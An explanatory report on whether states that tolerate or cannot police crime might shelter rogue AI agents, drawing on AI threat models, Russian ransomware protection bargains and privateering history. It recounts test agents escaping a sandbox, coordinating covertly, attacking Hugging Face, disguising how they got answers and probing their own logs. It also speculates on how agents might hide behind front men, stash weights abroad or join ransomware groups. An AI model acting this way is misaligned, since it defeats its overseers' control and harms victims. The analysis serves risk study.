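# Could uncooperative states become refuges for rogue AI?

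## What is a rogue AI agent, and why would its host country matter?

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own over long periods, against the wishes of those responsible for it, and that they cannot readily stop. Researchers have discussed such systems for some years, mostly as a hypothetical. In the summer of 2026, agents under test attacked real organisations, which made the subject more practical, including the question of how anyone would shut such a system down.

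A rogue AI agent's host country matters partly because the agent runs on machines there, and that country's government decides whether the police may go in and unplug them. The government might refuse another state's request to shut the machines down, as Russia has generally refused to act against the ransomware groups on its soil, or it might have lost control of the area where they are located. Whether an AI agent could keep running under such protection is an open question. Nobody has publicly documented one that does, so the arguments on both sides rest on human precedents, tests and models.

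### What an agent needs in order to run

Every current agent is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large file of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights by training the model, which is slow and expensive, but afterwards anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run it. Some companies keep the weights of their best models private and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A model on its own only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to software that carries out the commands it writes, feeds the results back and repeats the cycle, so the system can work through a task of many thousands of steps.

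Running a model costs far more than copying its weights. For example, a model whose weights are 600 billion numbers of one byte each takes up 600 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in about eighty minutes. To run at a useful speed, however, the model needs all its weights in the memory of specialised chips. At 80 gigabytes per chip, it takes eight chips just to hold them. Somebody also has to pay for electricity and cooling. The chips, power and cooling together are usually called compute. Smaller models need less compute, and some can run on a single desktop computer, but they are also less capable.

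The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional treats this running cost as the only limit on AI self-replication that is built into the technology. People would have to devise and enforce any others. A theft or leak of weights therefore does not by itself produce a lasting rogue agent, because the copy still needs somewhere to keep running.

The host country matters far more when a rogue agent is ownerless. An ownerless agent runs on resources it obtained itself, so no person or company operates it. A rogue agent may instead be running on the servers of the company that made it, in which case the company can still find the servers.

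### Rogue replication and sovereign agents

In 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described an early and influential version of the problem, which it called "rogue replication". In METR's threat model, as Longterm Wiki summarises it, agents operate without human control, acquire resources, evade shutdown and could grow until they can do the work of millions of people. Agents can use their resources to buy compute and run more copies of themselves, which can then earn or steal more resources.

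According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written digest of the post, METR thought that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down clusters of such agents if they stayed hidden. METR still gave low priority to a special test threshold for rogue replication, preferring to measure more general abilities such as autonomy and adaptation to new conditions. It was reasoning about what might happen, before any agent had done much of it. The agents it described would survive by hiding. A haven would give them another way to survive, because a government could protect them even if everyone knew where their machines were.

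The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence policy think tank, returned to the subject with a report on "sovereign agents" that reached the press in early November 2026. Its lead author, Ben Hayum, divides agents that have slipped human control into persistent agents, which still pursue a fixed, finite task, and sovereign agents, which pursue their own survival indefinitely. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie*, a Romanian news account of the report, Hayum sees several ways an ordinary agent could become sovereign. Somebody might instruct it to survive, it might receive a task so long or difficult that it never finishes, or it might work out that staying in operation is the best way to complete its task.

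*Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post in the voice of an AI system, lists seven capabilities from the report. Its format calls for caution, but its list is the most detailed in the coverage. Two of the capabilities make up "minimal" sovereignty: keeping one's own model and compute running, and revising one's own goals. The other five make up "expanded" sovereignty: acquiring resources, growing a distributed population, coordinating it, resisting shutdown and self-improvement.

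Hayum cites Conway, a platform that went online in February 2026, as an attempt to build a self-supporting agent. Its developers claimed to have built an AI that could support itself, reproduce and evolve without human help. Hayum notes that agents had limited abilities at the time and have advanced considerably since. Conway is therefore good evidence that people want to build such an agent, but not that they had succeeded. Hyperdimensional reports meetings with people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of self-supporting agents, either as performance art or because they believe software cannot be dangerous. If that is right, escape from a laboratory is only one way an ownerless agent could arise, and safety measures inside the large companies would not prevent the others.

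Hayum, writing for CNAS, classifies agents by their goals. Hyperdimensional, following the computer scientist Dawn Song and her co-authors, classifies them by how independently they operate, based on whether they choose their own tasks, pay for their own compute, can move their weights between providers and can adapt. An agent that rented its own servers to carry out one long but finite job would be persistent by Hayum's test and self-sovereign by Hyperdimensional's. Hyperdimensional's test is more useful to a host country because police can seize the machines an agent runs on, whatever its goal. The goal still affects how long the problem lasts, since an agent with a finite job may stop when the job is done.

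They also disagree about remedies. Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, a Serbian report on the CNAS paper, says the paper's recommendations include an American-led international effort to restrict the release of open-weight models, and liability for those who develop and release sovereign agents. Hyperdimensional argues that such agents are inevitable, that no ban on open weights would prevent them, and that wider access to such models might even help people defend themselves. Both of the CNAS remedies are limited by borders, because liability requires a defendant within reach of a court, and restricting releases requires the agreement of the countries where developers publish.

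### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case of a rogue agent so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for millions of users. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards deliberately loosened, in an environment its staff believed was sealed. *The "Rogue AI" Fallacy* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes how an agent used an unknown flaw in the environment's software installation tool to reach OpenAI's internal network. The agent moved from machine to machine until it found one with an internet connection, then searched for the answers to its test. The search led to Hugging Face because the test problems came from a public benchmark, and researchers often store such material there.

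Mouzouni, writing in July, describes a single agent. Investigations published in late August, one by OpenAI and one by METR with Redwood Research, a safety research group, found that many agents were involved. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another discovered a shared channel in an internal store of software packages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. They set up mailboxes and a system of vetoes, and began to sign their messages cryptographically after some agents impersonated others. About one in five looked into ways of tampering with their own records.

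The agents did all this only to score better on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to obtain the answer to any of them. They then spent days building tools to disguise where the answers came from, in case a grader checked their method. OpenAI's grader did not check, and the company found that the effort had not improved the agents' scores.

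Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. They turned back to OpenAI's infrastructure and carried on until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity and the company began to shut the runs down. The agents had run code on Hugging Face's servers and used a customer's account on another platform as a staging post, but they had not copied their weights or tried to procure replacement compute. As Hyperdimensional points out, the models ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, and as a last resort somebody could have walked up to the hardware and cut the power. OpenAI therefore needed no help from a foreign court, or permission from another company, to stop them.

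Suppose instead that one of the agents had copied a working set of weights to a rented server abroad. Shutting down the test would not have stopped that copy. OpenAI would have had to find the server and persuade its operator to switch it off. If that failed, it would have had to rely on the local authorities to step in.

### Were the agents rogue at all?

Several writers think the word "rogue" is misleading. Mouzouni argues that agents obey too well rather than rebel. He compares this one to a keen intern who is told to pass an exam and finds the answer key on somebody else's server. His editor sees the danger in "unbounded instructions". *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by long-standing critics of technological doom who claim no expertise in AI, finds little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition, though it does not conclude that there is nothing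 to worry about.

OpenAI's explanation is similar. According to War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, the company attributed much of the behaviour to reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend, and to reasoning about the test itself. The essay also reports that some agents planted tripwires to observe the presumed grader and pass the results to other agents, although their output shows that they expected this to end their run. This ought to count in the sceptics' favour, because an agent that accepts its own termination for the sake of a test score is a poor example of a machine trying to survive. The essay describes the behaviour as disturbing, however, because the group as a whole stood to gain from the loss of its members.

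The sceptics are probably right that badly bounded instructions caused the behaviour. If so, better instructions and tighter test environments should prevent a good deal of it, and an agent whose task has ended has no reason to look for a refuge. But the sceptics' argument is narrower than its title suggests. Hyperdimensional's case for self-preservation requires no consciousness or will, only a long task that losing compute, money or credentials would disrupt. Hayum's never-ending task is an example of an unbounded instruction, and an agent that obeys such an instruction too well could be very hard to stop.

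In voluntary guidance of 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA defined a "control incident" as significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. The definition does not depend on the agent's motive.

### Can an agent support itself?

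The evidence that an agent could support itself after breaking out is much weaker than the evidence that it could break out. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 empirical studies and graded the evidence for eight properties that an uncontrollable system would need. It rated six of them, including strategic deception and self-preservation, as "weakly plausible". It rated autonomous replication lower, as "speculative", because the two studies that addressed it had conflicting results. These grades describe the quality of the evidence and are not probabilities.

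Uuk and colleagues also use a distinction from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions until they can no longer oversee them. In active loss of control, the system itself works around human oversight. Uuk and colleagues deal only with active loss of control that no human intended, so their grades don't apply when somebody releases an agent deliberately.

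Their review covers only systems available by mid-2025, and part of it is now out of date. None of the 19 studies scored well on external validity, which is whether a laboratory result holds in the real world. The Hugging Face attack happened in the real world, and it showed that agents could leave a test environment, coordinate in large numbers and stay active for days after their target had locked them out. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a smaller finding by Britain's AI Security Institute. In 10 of 122 test runs in July, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people. One tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer, who refused. The investigators found no resulting harm. The agents had internet access and some safeguards were switched off, so the figure is not evidence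 of how ordinary products behave.

None of this shows that agents can support themselves. ITWeb observes that the July agents earned nothing, held no funds and bought no compute, and that somebody else paid for every machine they touched. The central finding of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) was that agents used internally at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. But METR said those means were limited, and being able to start a deployment inside a company doesn't show that an agent could pay for one outside it.

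ITWeb argues that ownerless agents are close and require no new research, because everything they need can already be obtained. Payment systems for machines exist, a cryptocurrency wallet has no administrator who can close it, and agents have already earned money from online work, which can buy compute. Hyperdimensional goes further, suggesting that today's best systems may already have the necessary abilities. Even if both are right about these components, an agent may not be able to sustain itself. It has to earn more than it costs to run, month after month, while its customers, payment services and compute providers remain free to drop it. There is no public record of an agent doing this for long without human help. There may never be a clean experiment either, because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, responsible researchers cannot test the most dangerous properties under fully realistic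 conditions.

How an agent makes money also affects its choice of country. Hyperdimensional expects agents to compete for online piecework until it pays no more than subsistence, which would make crime attractive to those that can commit it. A law-abiding agent that paid its rent might not need a haven, provided the law allowed it to exist. One that lived by theft and extortion would attract the police, and by Hyperdimensional's argument, a general ban on self-supporting agents would push more of them into crime.

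### Three kinds of haven

A state's police can generally operate only within its own territory. To have evidence gathered or property seized elsewhere, the state has to ask the other state, usually through a formal procedure called mutual legal assistance. A non-cooperating state does not act on such requests. A haven is a territory where, for this or some other reason, an agent faces a much lower risk of removal than elsewhere. Territory matters even for software that can spread copies over many countries at once, because each copy runs somewhere and somebody there can switch it off.

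Havens arise through state sponsorship, tolerance or incapacity. A sponsor actively helps, as North Korea's government does when it trains and directs hackers who steal cryptocurrency on its behalf. A state that sponsored a rogue agent could remove nearly all the difficulties of operating independently by supplying chips, electricity and money and keeping foreign investigators out. The agent would no longer have to keep its own hosting going, which is the first item on Hayum's list, so even a fairly weak system might last for years. But it would depend on the government, which could cut the power if it owned the building. If the government also directed the agent, the agent would have an operator again, and other states would know whom to hold responsible.

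A state that tolerates a rogue agent chooses not to act against it, as Russia has done with ransomware groups that leave Russian targets alone. The agent would avoid police raids and server seizures, but it would still have to make money from customers or victims, rent machines and avoid becoming a nuisance to its hosts. Human criminals can understand such unwritten terms, and their nearby families and property give the authorities leverage over them. It is not clear what would give the authorities similar leverage over an agent.

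Incapacity means that the state would act if it could. Along Myanmar's border with Thailand, for example, armed groups outside the central government's control have sheltered online fraud compounds. A court order from the capital would pose little threat to an agent running on a server there. The agent would be more at risk from power cuts, the loss of an internet connection that runs through a neighbouring country, and the local commander, who might sell the chips.

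## How do ransomware groups stay safe in states that tolerate them?

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Many groups steal the files first and threaten to publish them. Much of the business runs from Russia, where some well-known suspects live fairly normal lives. In December 2019, for example, the United States indicted Igor Turashev, a member of the group Evil Corp, and offered a reward for information leading to his arrest. Three years later he and his company came third in a hackathon organised by Wagner, the Russian mercenary group, according to *Evil Corp* (2024), a joint paper by Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and the Australian Federal Police.

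Russia does not extradite its own citizens, which keeps Russian ransomware operators out of foreign courts, but Russian police could still arrest them at home. They seldom do because of a tolerance bargain, an unwritten understanding that a state will leave offenders alone as long as they spare its interests and are useful to it. In Russia the bargain has roughly four terms: don't attack domestic or allied targets, do favours when asked, share money or contacts with people who can offer protection, and stay out of politics.

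Researchers have to infer these terms from malware, leaked conversations and the pattern of arrests. *Dark Covenant* (2021), a report by the security company Recorded Future, traced the relationship to both spoken and unspoken agreements. The latest edition, *Dark Covenant 3.0* (October 2025), no longer describes Russia as a uniform haven but as a "managed market", in which criminals' safety depends on their usefulness to the state.

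### Leaving domestic targets alone

The evidence is strongest for the condition that groups spare computers in the host state, because criminals build it into their software. In May 2021 a group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to much of the eastern United States. Its malware carried a fixed list of countries, mainly former Soviet republics, where it would not install itself. Programs of this type check the computer's language settings or installed keyboards when they start, and quit if they find one that matches a listed country. Krebs on Security's *Try This One Weird Trick Russian Hackers Hate* (2021) discussed a script that makes a Windows computer appear to have a Russian keyboard, as a simple defence.

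The journalist Brian Krebs, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Adding a Russian Keyboard to Protect against Ransomware* (2021), explains that Russian authorities generally don't open a cybercrime case against a local unless a person or company inside the country complains as a victim. A group with no victims in Russia can therefore avoid a case there without any official promising to protect it.

LockBit 3.0, another widely used ransomware program, has an optional language check. If whoever built the copy switched the check on, the program spares machines set to languages that include Tatar (Russia), Romanian (Moldova) and Arabic (Syria), according to a 2023 advisory on the site of IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. Arabic (Syria) may be on the list because Russia was allied with the Syrian government at the time.

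Conti, one of the largest gangs, with more than 100 salaried employees (Krebs on Security, 2022), also checked its targets by hand. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Conti announced its support for the Russian government, and within days a Ukrainian researcher published its internal messages. *Conti Leaks*, a study of about 200,000 messages by the security company Trellix, recounts that members were frightened to find "OOO", the Russian equivalent of "Ltd", in a list of victims. They also had a "stop" on Chinese targets. These precautions could backfire. In August 2021 a manager was furious that somebody had left a module for avoiding former Soviet countries in a new ransomware program, because the module allowed outside researchers to link the program to the group's older malware.

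Since May 2024, Recorded Future has seen ransomware operators extend the ban on attacks to the BRICS countries, a bloc that includes China, India and Brazil. The ban doesn't seem to have protected India much, since it had more victims listed on extortion sites in 2024 than any other Asian country. Some groups probably ignore the ban. An Indian complaint wouldn't start a case in Russia, so a group that attacks India takes a smaller risk than one that attacks a company in Moscow.

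### Favours, money and friends

The Conti messages contain several apparent requests from the security services. In April 2021 a manager called Mango asked a senior colleague, Professor, whether the group worked on politics. Mango had heard from an outside contact who said he could get into the email of a journalist at Bellingcat, the investigative group that had looked into the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The contact mentioned Navalny and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Mango asked if they were patriots, and Professor replied that of course they were. Later evidence makes the exchange harder to dismiss as a boast. After the leak, Bellingcat's director said that his organisation had earlier received an anonymous tip about such a hack, carried out on FSB orders (The Intercept, 2022).

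Conti had also broken into Academi, an American private military company, in July 2020. Conti's boss, Stern, told his staff to look mainly for chats, contracts, emails and accounts, and Trellix traces the request to one of two "offices" that members mention elsewhere. One of these offices was probably the FSB's St Petersburg headquarters. That month Stern said somebody outside the group was paying the group, and Professor said the outsiders wanted a lot of material on Covid. *Leaked Ransomware Docs Show Conti Helping Putin From the Shadows* (Burgess, 2022) quotes Kimberly Goody, a Mandiant analyst, who thinks the two men expected this outsider to help if the police ever came for them.

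Burgess calls Conti's links to the state ad hoc, and Goody thinks only a few senior people had them. Neither Burgess nor The Intercept concludes that Conti was an arm of the state. The ordinary programmers seem to have known about the links mostly through gossip. One tester, Angelo, told a colleague that Stern was close to the FSB and that without him they would all have ended up like REvil, a rival group whose members Russia had just arrested.

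Evil Corp had closer ties to the Russian state. According to *Evil Corp*, Russian intelligence services tasked the group before 2019 with attacks and espionage against NATO allies. The paper treats this as exceptional, well beyond the usual protection and payoffs. The group's leader, Maksim Yakubets, worked with his father, brother and cousins, and together they extorted at least $300 million over more than ten years. His father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former high-ranking FSB officer, introduced the group to intelligence officials. After the United States imposed sanctions in December 2019, Benderskiy provided senior members with security and made sure the Russian authorities did not pursue them. According to a news article on a Tufts University site, American officials also alleged that Yakubets's job at a company founded by a former prosecutor-general's son was a cover.

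The NCA and its partners draw partly on police intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. *Operation Cronos continues*, a commentary by the security company Sophos, accepts that Benderskiy protected the group but considers its other links to the state less clear, since the work for the intelligence services seems to predate the 2019 indictment. The protection may therefore have continued after this work ended, in which case family connections mattered more to the group's safety than any continuing usefulness to the state.

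There is less evidence about money. Recorded Future thinks criminals most likely pay the security services for protection, but it cannot tell whether Professor was bribing his contacts in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, or informing for them. Stern's remark suggests that the services paid the criminals at least some money. On a criminal forum, one user supposed that the developers of Lumma, a program that steals passwords, had to give a cut to the "structures" in Russia, but thought this was still better than working on American territory. Another warned that the money would run out and "your own will eat you to the bone."

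### Politics and the limits of protection

Staying out of politics seems to mean not causing trouble for the authorities. It can't mean avoiding political work, since both Conti and Evil Corp did some. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 2.0* (January 2023) examined how the invasion of Ukraine affected the criminals' choice of victims and their ties to the state. Some groups had pledged loyalty to the Kremlin and others had split up. Conti softened its declaration within hours. Attacks that do serious harm abroad don't necessarily cause trouble for the authorities at home. Recovering from Conti's 2021 attack on its health service was costing Ireland 100 million euros, and the gang was still operating the following year.

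A state that tolerates ransomware groups may still arrest their members when foreign pressure rises, as Russia did with REvil. The group had spread ransomware to thousands of businesses through the servers of Kaseya, a software company. President Biden urged President Putin to act against such groups, and in January 2022 the FSB detained 14 suspects in raids across Russia. By then REvil had been inactive for months. Weeks after the arrests, Russia invaded Ukraine, and the case dropped out of the news.

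Only eight of the 14 came to court, and the charges concerned stolen payment cards rather than ransomware. *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court* (Dissent, 2024) translates a Russian newspaper's report that a military court in St Petersburg convicted four men in October 2024 and sentenced them to up to six and a half years. In June 2025 another court gave the other four five years each but released them at once because it counted their time in detention. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) adds that the court confiscated two BMWs, a Mercedes and more than a million dollars in cash. Recorded Future describes the sentences as suspended, which does not match the court's decisions. Allan Liska, an analyst at Recorded Future, told Burgess in 2022 that any arrests at Conti would resemble the action against REvil, with most of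 the suspects quietly released after a month or so. That may well have happened to the six who never faced charges, but the men released in 2025 had waited more than three years for a verdict.

Other domestic cases also show uneven protection. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of Cryptex and two related money-laundering services. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of $16 million in roubles. Recorded Future argues that nobody could have prepared such a large operation so quickly, so Russian authorities had probably been watching Cryptex for some time and acted when the disadvantages of protecting it became too great. By contrast, German police have identified Vitalii Kovalev as Stern, but Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against him by September 2025. It attributes the difference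 to Conti having supplied intelligence, while Cryptex only handled money.

Rivalry between agencies could also explain some of this. Conti members believed that the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic, while the ordinary police were on the Americans' side. In November 2021 one member reported strange cars in the yard and said his lawyers had advised him to do nothing until a court date had passed. Even Angelo may have put too much faith in Stern. In July 2024 Russian media reported the arrest of a man whom German police had named as Angelo.

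Russia sometimes protects people even after foreign courts have convicted them. In the prisoner exchange of August 2024, the United States released Vladislav Klyushin, who with others had made $93 million by trading on stolen company information, and Roman Seleznev, who had stolen payment card data. Klyushin's company had contracts with the Kremlin, one of his co-defendants was a military intelligence officer, and Seleznev's father was a member of the Russian parliament. Recorded Future thinks these connections probably explain why Russia wanted them back. The same exchange freed Vadim Krasikov, who was serving a sentence for a Berlin assassination that Benderskiy reportedly organised. In February 2025 the United States also released Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty to laundering billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and Russia dropped its own case against him. A gang member without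 such connections could not count on similar treatment.

### What bulletproof hosting firms supply

Ransomware groups need servers to control infected computers, store stolen files and run the websites where they threaten their victims. A normal hosting company will usually close an account used for these purposes after enough complaints. A bulletproof hosting firm rents out much the same equipment and internet addresses, but ignores complaints and police requests. It may also accept payment from customers who hide their identity, and move them to new addresses when other networks block the old ones. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) classes such firms as "threat activity enablers".

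Hosting firms also need the state's tolerance, and they can lose it. In April 2025 Russian police arrested the chief executive and a co-founder of Aeza, a hosting company, for allegedly hosting BlackSprut, an online drug market that had advertised on billboards in Moscow. Aeza had also hosted part of Doppelgänger, a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign, and had its headquarters in Wagner's former building. Recorded Future suggests that the drug market's domestic customers made Aeza a political embarrassment. After the arrests, Aeza's clients complained of downtime and suspended payments, and competitors offered to host them.

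The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Aeza later in 2025. The company moved some of its infrastructure to a Serbian provider and a British one, but still relied on Russian payment systems. Another provider, Stark Industries, moved some infrastructure to Moscow before it was sanctioned, even though it had reportedly cooperated with Western police. The term "bulletproof" is therefore an exaggeration, because customers get more time and fewer questions, but the provider may still hand over its data or collapse.

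A rogue agent could use such a firm to host mailboxes, relays and backup copies of its weights. But the firm might not have the chips needed to run a large model, because hosting websites for stolen files doesn't require them.

### Could an AI agent make the same bargain?

No AI agent is publicly known to have asked a government for protection. The human cases suggest that an agent could offer most of what the Russian bargain requires, but would have trouble convincing a government to trust its promises.

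An agent could easily promise to leave domestic targets alone, and could add a language check to any malware it wrote. The host state could read that check, but could not predict what the agent would do next by reading its weights. Nobody had told the agents in the July 2026 break-in to attack Hugging Face. An agent could accept a ban on Russian targets and still break into a Russian server to reach something it needed for its task. A Russian victim would complain, as now, but the police would have to work out which agent, or which copy of it, was responsible.

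The host might instead rely on the agent having something to lose. Breaking the promise would gain the agent an amount *G*, but the host would catch it with probability *p*, and it would then lose a deposit *D* and the value *F* of its future under protection. An agent that weighs gains against losses keeps its promise when *p*(*D* + *F*) is greater than *G*. If a forbidden theft would bring in $1 million and the host catches half of all offenders, *D* and *F* together must exceed $2 million. Criminals already use deposits in this way. Recorded Future reports that some ransomware programmes have begun to ask new partners for about $5,000 as trust has declined on criminal forums. A deposit of that size would make almost no difference here, so nearly all the deterrence would have to come from the agent's fear of losing its future under protection, whereas a human offender would also risk prison.

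By this calculation, an agent that wants to keep running indefinitely, which Hayum calls a sovereign agent, has a large *F* and might keep its promise to the host state fairly reliably. An agent with a finite task has less to lose as the job nears completion, and could break its promise on the last day without losing anything. The calculation fails for an agent that gives its own survival little weight. Some of the July agents set tripwires that they expected to end their own runs, and a threat to switch them off would not have deterred them much.

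A capable hacking agent's best offer would be favours, such as stealing emails for an intelligence service around the clock. Its patrons could check each delivery before extending their protection, so they would not need to trust it much. But they might not need to bargain with it at all. Security services cannot copy a human hacker's skill, so they have to keep him willing by paying or frightening him. One forum user predicted that hackers recruited by the Russian government would work "in a golden cage with a collar." If the authorities controlled the machines an agent ran on, they could try to copy its weights and run a version that took orders from them. If the agent was built on an open-weight model, they could download the same model instead. The agent would then have only its stolen access, its tools, its money and the deniability of using an outsider to bargain with.

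Secrecy would also be a problem. One leak exposed years of Conti's dealings, and an agent's records could be just as damaging. A foreign investigator who obtained a copy of the agent with its memory intact could question it as often as he liked. An official who had dealt with the agent would have reason to worry that it had kept his messages and might use them against him.

Money is simpler for an AI agent to offer, because an official can verify a cryptocurrency payment without trusting the sender. Contacts would be harder to make, because an agent has no relatives in the security services or childhood friends in the police, and it cannot spend years gaining somebody's trust in person. It could pay for introductions, but a paid go-between has less reason than a relative to stand by it when protecting it becomes risky.

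A rogue AI would need good judgement about unwritten rules to stay out of trouble. The Russian hosting company Aeza helped a pro-Kremlin campaign, and its bosses still went to jail over a drug market. The AI could follow the news and look for patterns in the arrests, as human criminals do, but it would be less likely to hear private warnings from a lawyer or relative. A self-supporting AI might also become a political issue simply because people found out about it, however carefully it chose its victims.

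### What hold would the host have?

Russia can pressure a human hacker in many ways short of a long prison sentence. The police can follow him, search his flat, hold him for a few weeks or take his car. Western indictments add to this pressure, because a man who risks arrest abroad depends more on the state that shelters him. Recorded Future describes how the authorities have harassed some Conti members without seriously prosecuting them, which keeps them obedient and available for work.

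None of these measures works directly on an agent, but the host would have other options. If the agent's only working copy ran in one building, the authorities could shut it down without a trial. They could also take smaller steps, such as reducing its electricity supply, seizing a few servers or freezing money it kept with a local exchange. The state would then have more control over the agent than it has over most criminals.

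The host's hold on the agent weakens once the agent has a copy elsewhere. A backup of its weights on a foreign disk could survive a raid that destroyed every machine in the host country. The agent would lose its compute and any money it could not move, which might disable it for a long time but would not necessarily destroy it. Yakubets cannot leave a copy of himself in another country, and his father, brother and cousins cannot easily move either. A host that wanted lasting influence over an agent would therefore try to keep its compute and money inside the country. The agent would have good reason to keep some of both abroad, and it might not tell the host.

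### Hiding behind people

All this assumes that the agent negotiates openly and that officials know what they are dealing with. The agent could instead have a front man register a company, rent the servers and pay the bribes, so that officials thought they were protecting an ordinary criminal. They would have their usual leverage over him, since he has a home, a family and perhaps property they could confiscate. But if he only follows the agent's instructions, he cannot guarantee its behaviour. If they arrested him, the agent would lose the use of his signature and bank account, but it would look for somebody else. If he directs the agent himself, it is no longer ownerless, and the police are again dealing with a criminal who uses software.

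People who help a rogue AI might not know what they are working for. Conti recruited English speakers aged 18 to 25 to phone its victims for $450 to $500 a month, and according to Trellix, it presented the job as remote work for an online store abroad. An AI agent could try a similar story, perhaps using false identities as one agent did in the British tests.

An agent might also join a ransomware group as an affiliate, a partner who breaks into companies using the group's software in return for a share of the ransom. Affiliates commonly deal with operators under aliases. According to Recorded Future, some programmes require a deposit, regular activity (one bans members after ten days without any) and no attacks on protected targets. Operators prefer Russian speakers because they suspect English speakers of being researchers or police. An agent that could hack well might meet most of these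 conditions without speaking to a government official, and would then benefit from whatever tolerance the group enjoyed.

A rogue AI that worked with a ransomware group would share the group's weaknesses too. Operators cheat affiliates, and a partner under an alias can appeal only to the forum's administrators. In July 2025 an affiliate accused the Qilin group of failing to pay its share of the ransoms from 14 victims, and the forum closed the case without penalising Qilin. The AI would also lack the kind of personal protection that Benderskiy gave Evil Corp. An affiliate or anonymous tenant is safe mainly because nobody has a reason to look for it. If Western governments made finding it a priority, it would have no patron in Moscow to argue on its behalf, and the group or hosting firm would lose little by giving it up.

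## What happened when states licensed private raiders?

Russia's bargain with its ransomware groups is unwritten, so officials can deny that it exists. For several centuries, European governments made a similar bargain openly and in writing with privateers, which were privately owned ships licensed to capture enemy merchant ships and keep most of the proceeds. Governments gained a fighting force they didn't have to pay for, but they had to stop the well-armed crews from robbing neutrals, allies and their own subjects. They managed this tolerably well during wars and badly afterwards.

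### Licence, bond and court

A letter of marque was a privateer's licence. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Letters of marque* dates the earliest to 1293. Governments also used private ships in peacetime, letting a merchant robbed by foreigners capture goods of equal value from the robbers' countrymen (Egloff, 2017, *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering*). By the eighteenth century, the letter was mainly a wartime commission against a named enemy.

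The licence belonged to a particular captain and ship. *Misson [part iii] Letter of Marque* transcribes the declaration that William Dampier made in person before the High Court of Admiralty in London on 13 October 1702. He gave his ship's name (the St George), size (about 260 tons) and armament (22 guns). With this record, the court could trace any later complaint about the ship to him.

Before the captain sailed, other people, called sureties, had to guarantee his good behaviour with a bond, which they would forfeit if he broke his instructions. The National Archives' *Warrants, Bonds and Bails for Letters of Marque* records that from 1689 an officer of the court certified that the sureties could pay. In the War of 1812, the United States required a bond of $5,000, or $10,000 for a ship with more than 150 men. A rich capture could be worth far more, so the bond alone would not have deterred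 a greedy captain. But the sureties stayed on land, where a court could easily reach them, so they had good reason to be careful about whom they backed.

The licensing system depended mainly on the prize court. According to The National Archives' *How to look for records of... High Court of Admiralty*, the court decided whether a captor had taken a ship lawfully and what should happen to it and its contents. If the capture was lawful, the court condemned the ship, and the captor could sell it and the cargo to buyers who knew that nobody could reclaim them. If not, the owners got their ship back and the privateer risked being condemned as a pirate, according to TRT World's *‘Pirates’ of the Caribbean*. A captain who seized a ship without the court's approval would have trouble selling it or its cargo.

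The owners and crew divided the proceeds under a contract they had made before sailing, and many sailors served for a share instead of wages. The state took less over time. The *Naval Prize Act 1739* dropped the requirement that privateers guarantee payment of the Lord High Admiral's traditional tenth. A privateer that recaptured a friendly merchant ship had to return it to its owners for a reward called salvage. British statutes set salvage at between an eighth and a half of the ship's value, depending on how long the enemy had held it.

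At first, officials had little chance to turn away bad captains, because both the 1739 Act and the *Naval Prize, etc. Act 1756* required the Admiralty to license any British owner who asked and gave the usual security. In the *Naval Prize Act 1758*, Parliament complained about "Piracies and Robberies". Many of the culprits were small vessels that were privateers or pretended to be, and Parliament let the Admiralty refuse them licences.

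### Piracy after the peace of 1713

Britain, France and Spain all used privateers in the War of the Spanish Succession. When Britain made peace at Utrecht in 1713, its letters of marque lapsed. The Royal Navy also shrank from about 50,000 men to under 15,000 by 1715. This left many sailors looking for work, including thousands who knew how to capture a merchant ship but could no longer do so legally.

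Some of them found a haven at Nassau in the Bahamas, where French and Spanish raids during the war had left no working government to stop them. Benjamin Hornigold, who had probably been a privateer, raided Spanish vessels from there and tried to leave English ones alone, as if his licence were still in force. In 1716 his crew voted him out for sparing English ships. Edward Teach, later known as Blackbeard, was one of his followers.

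New licences made matters worse. In late 1715 the governor of Jamaica, Lord Archibald Hamilton, commissioned several ships to hunt pirates. One of the captains, Henry Jennings, instead raided a Spanish camp in Florida, where salvage crews were recovering silver from a wrecked treasure fleet. Hamilton was supposed to control the raiders, but he had a financial interest in some of the ships and stood to profit from their raids. The British government had him arrested and sent home.

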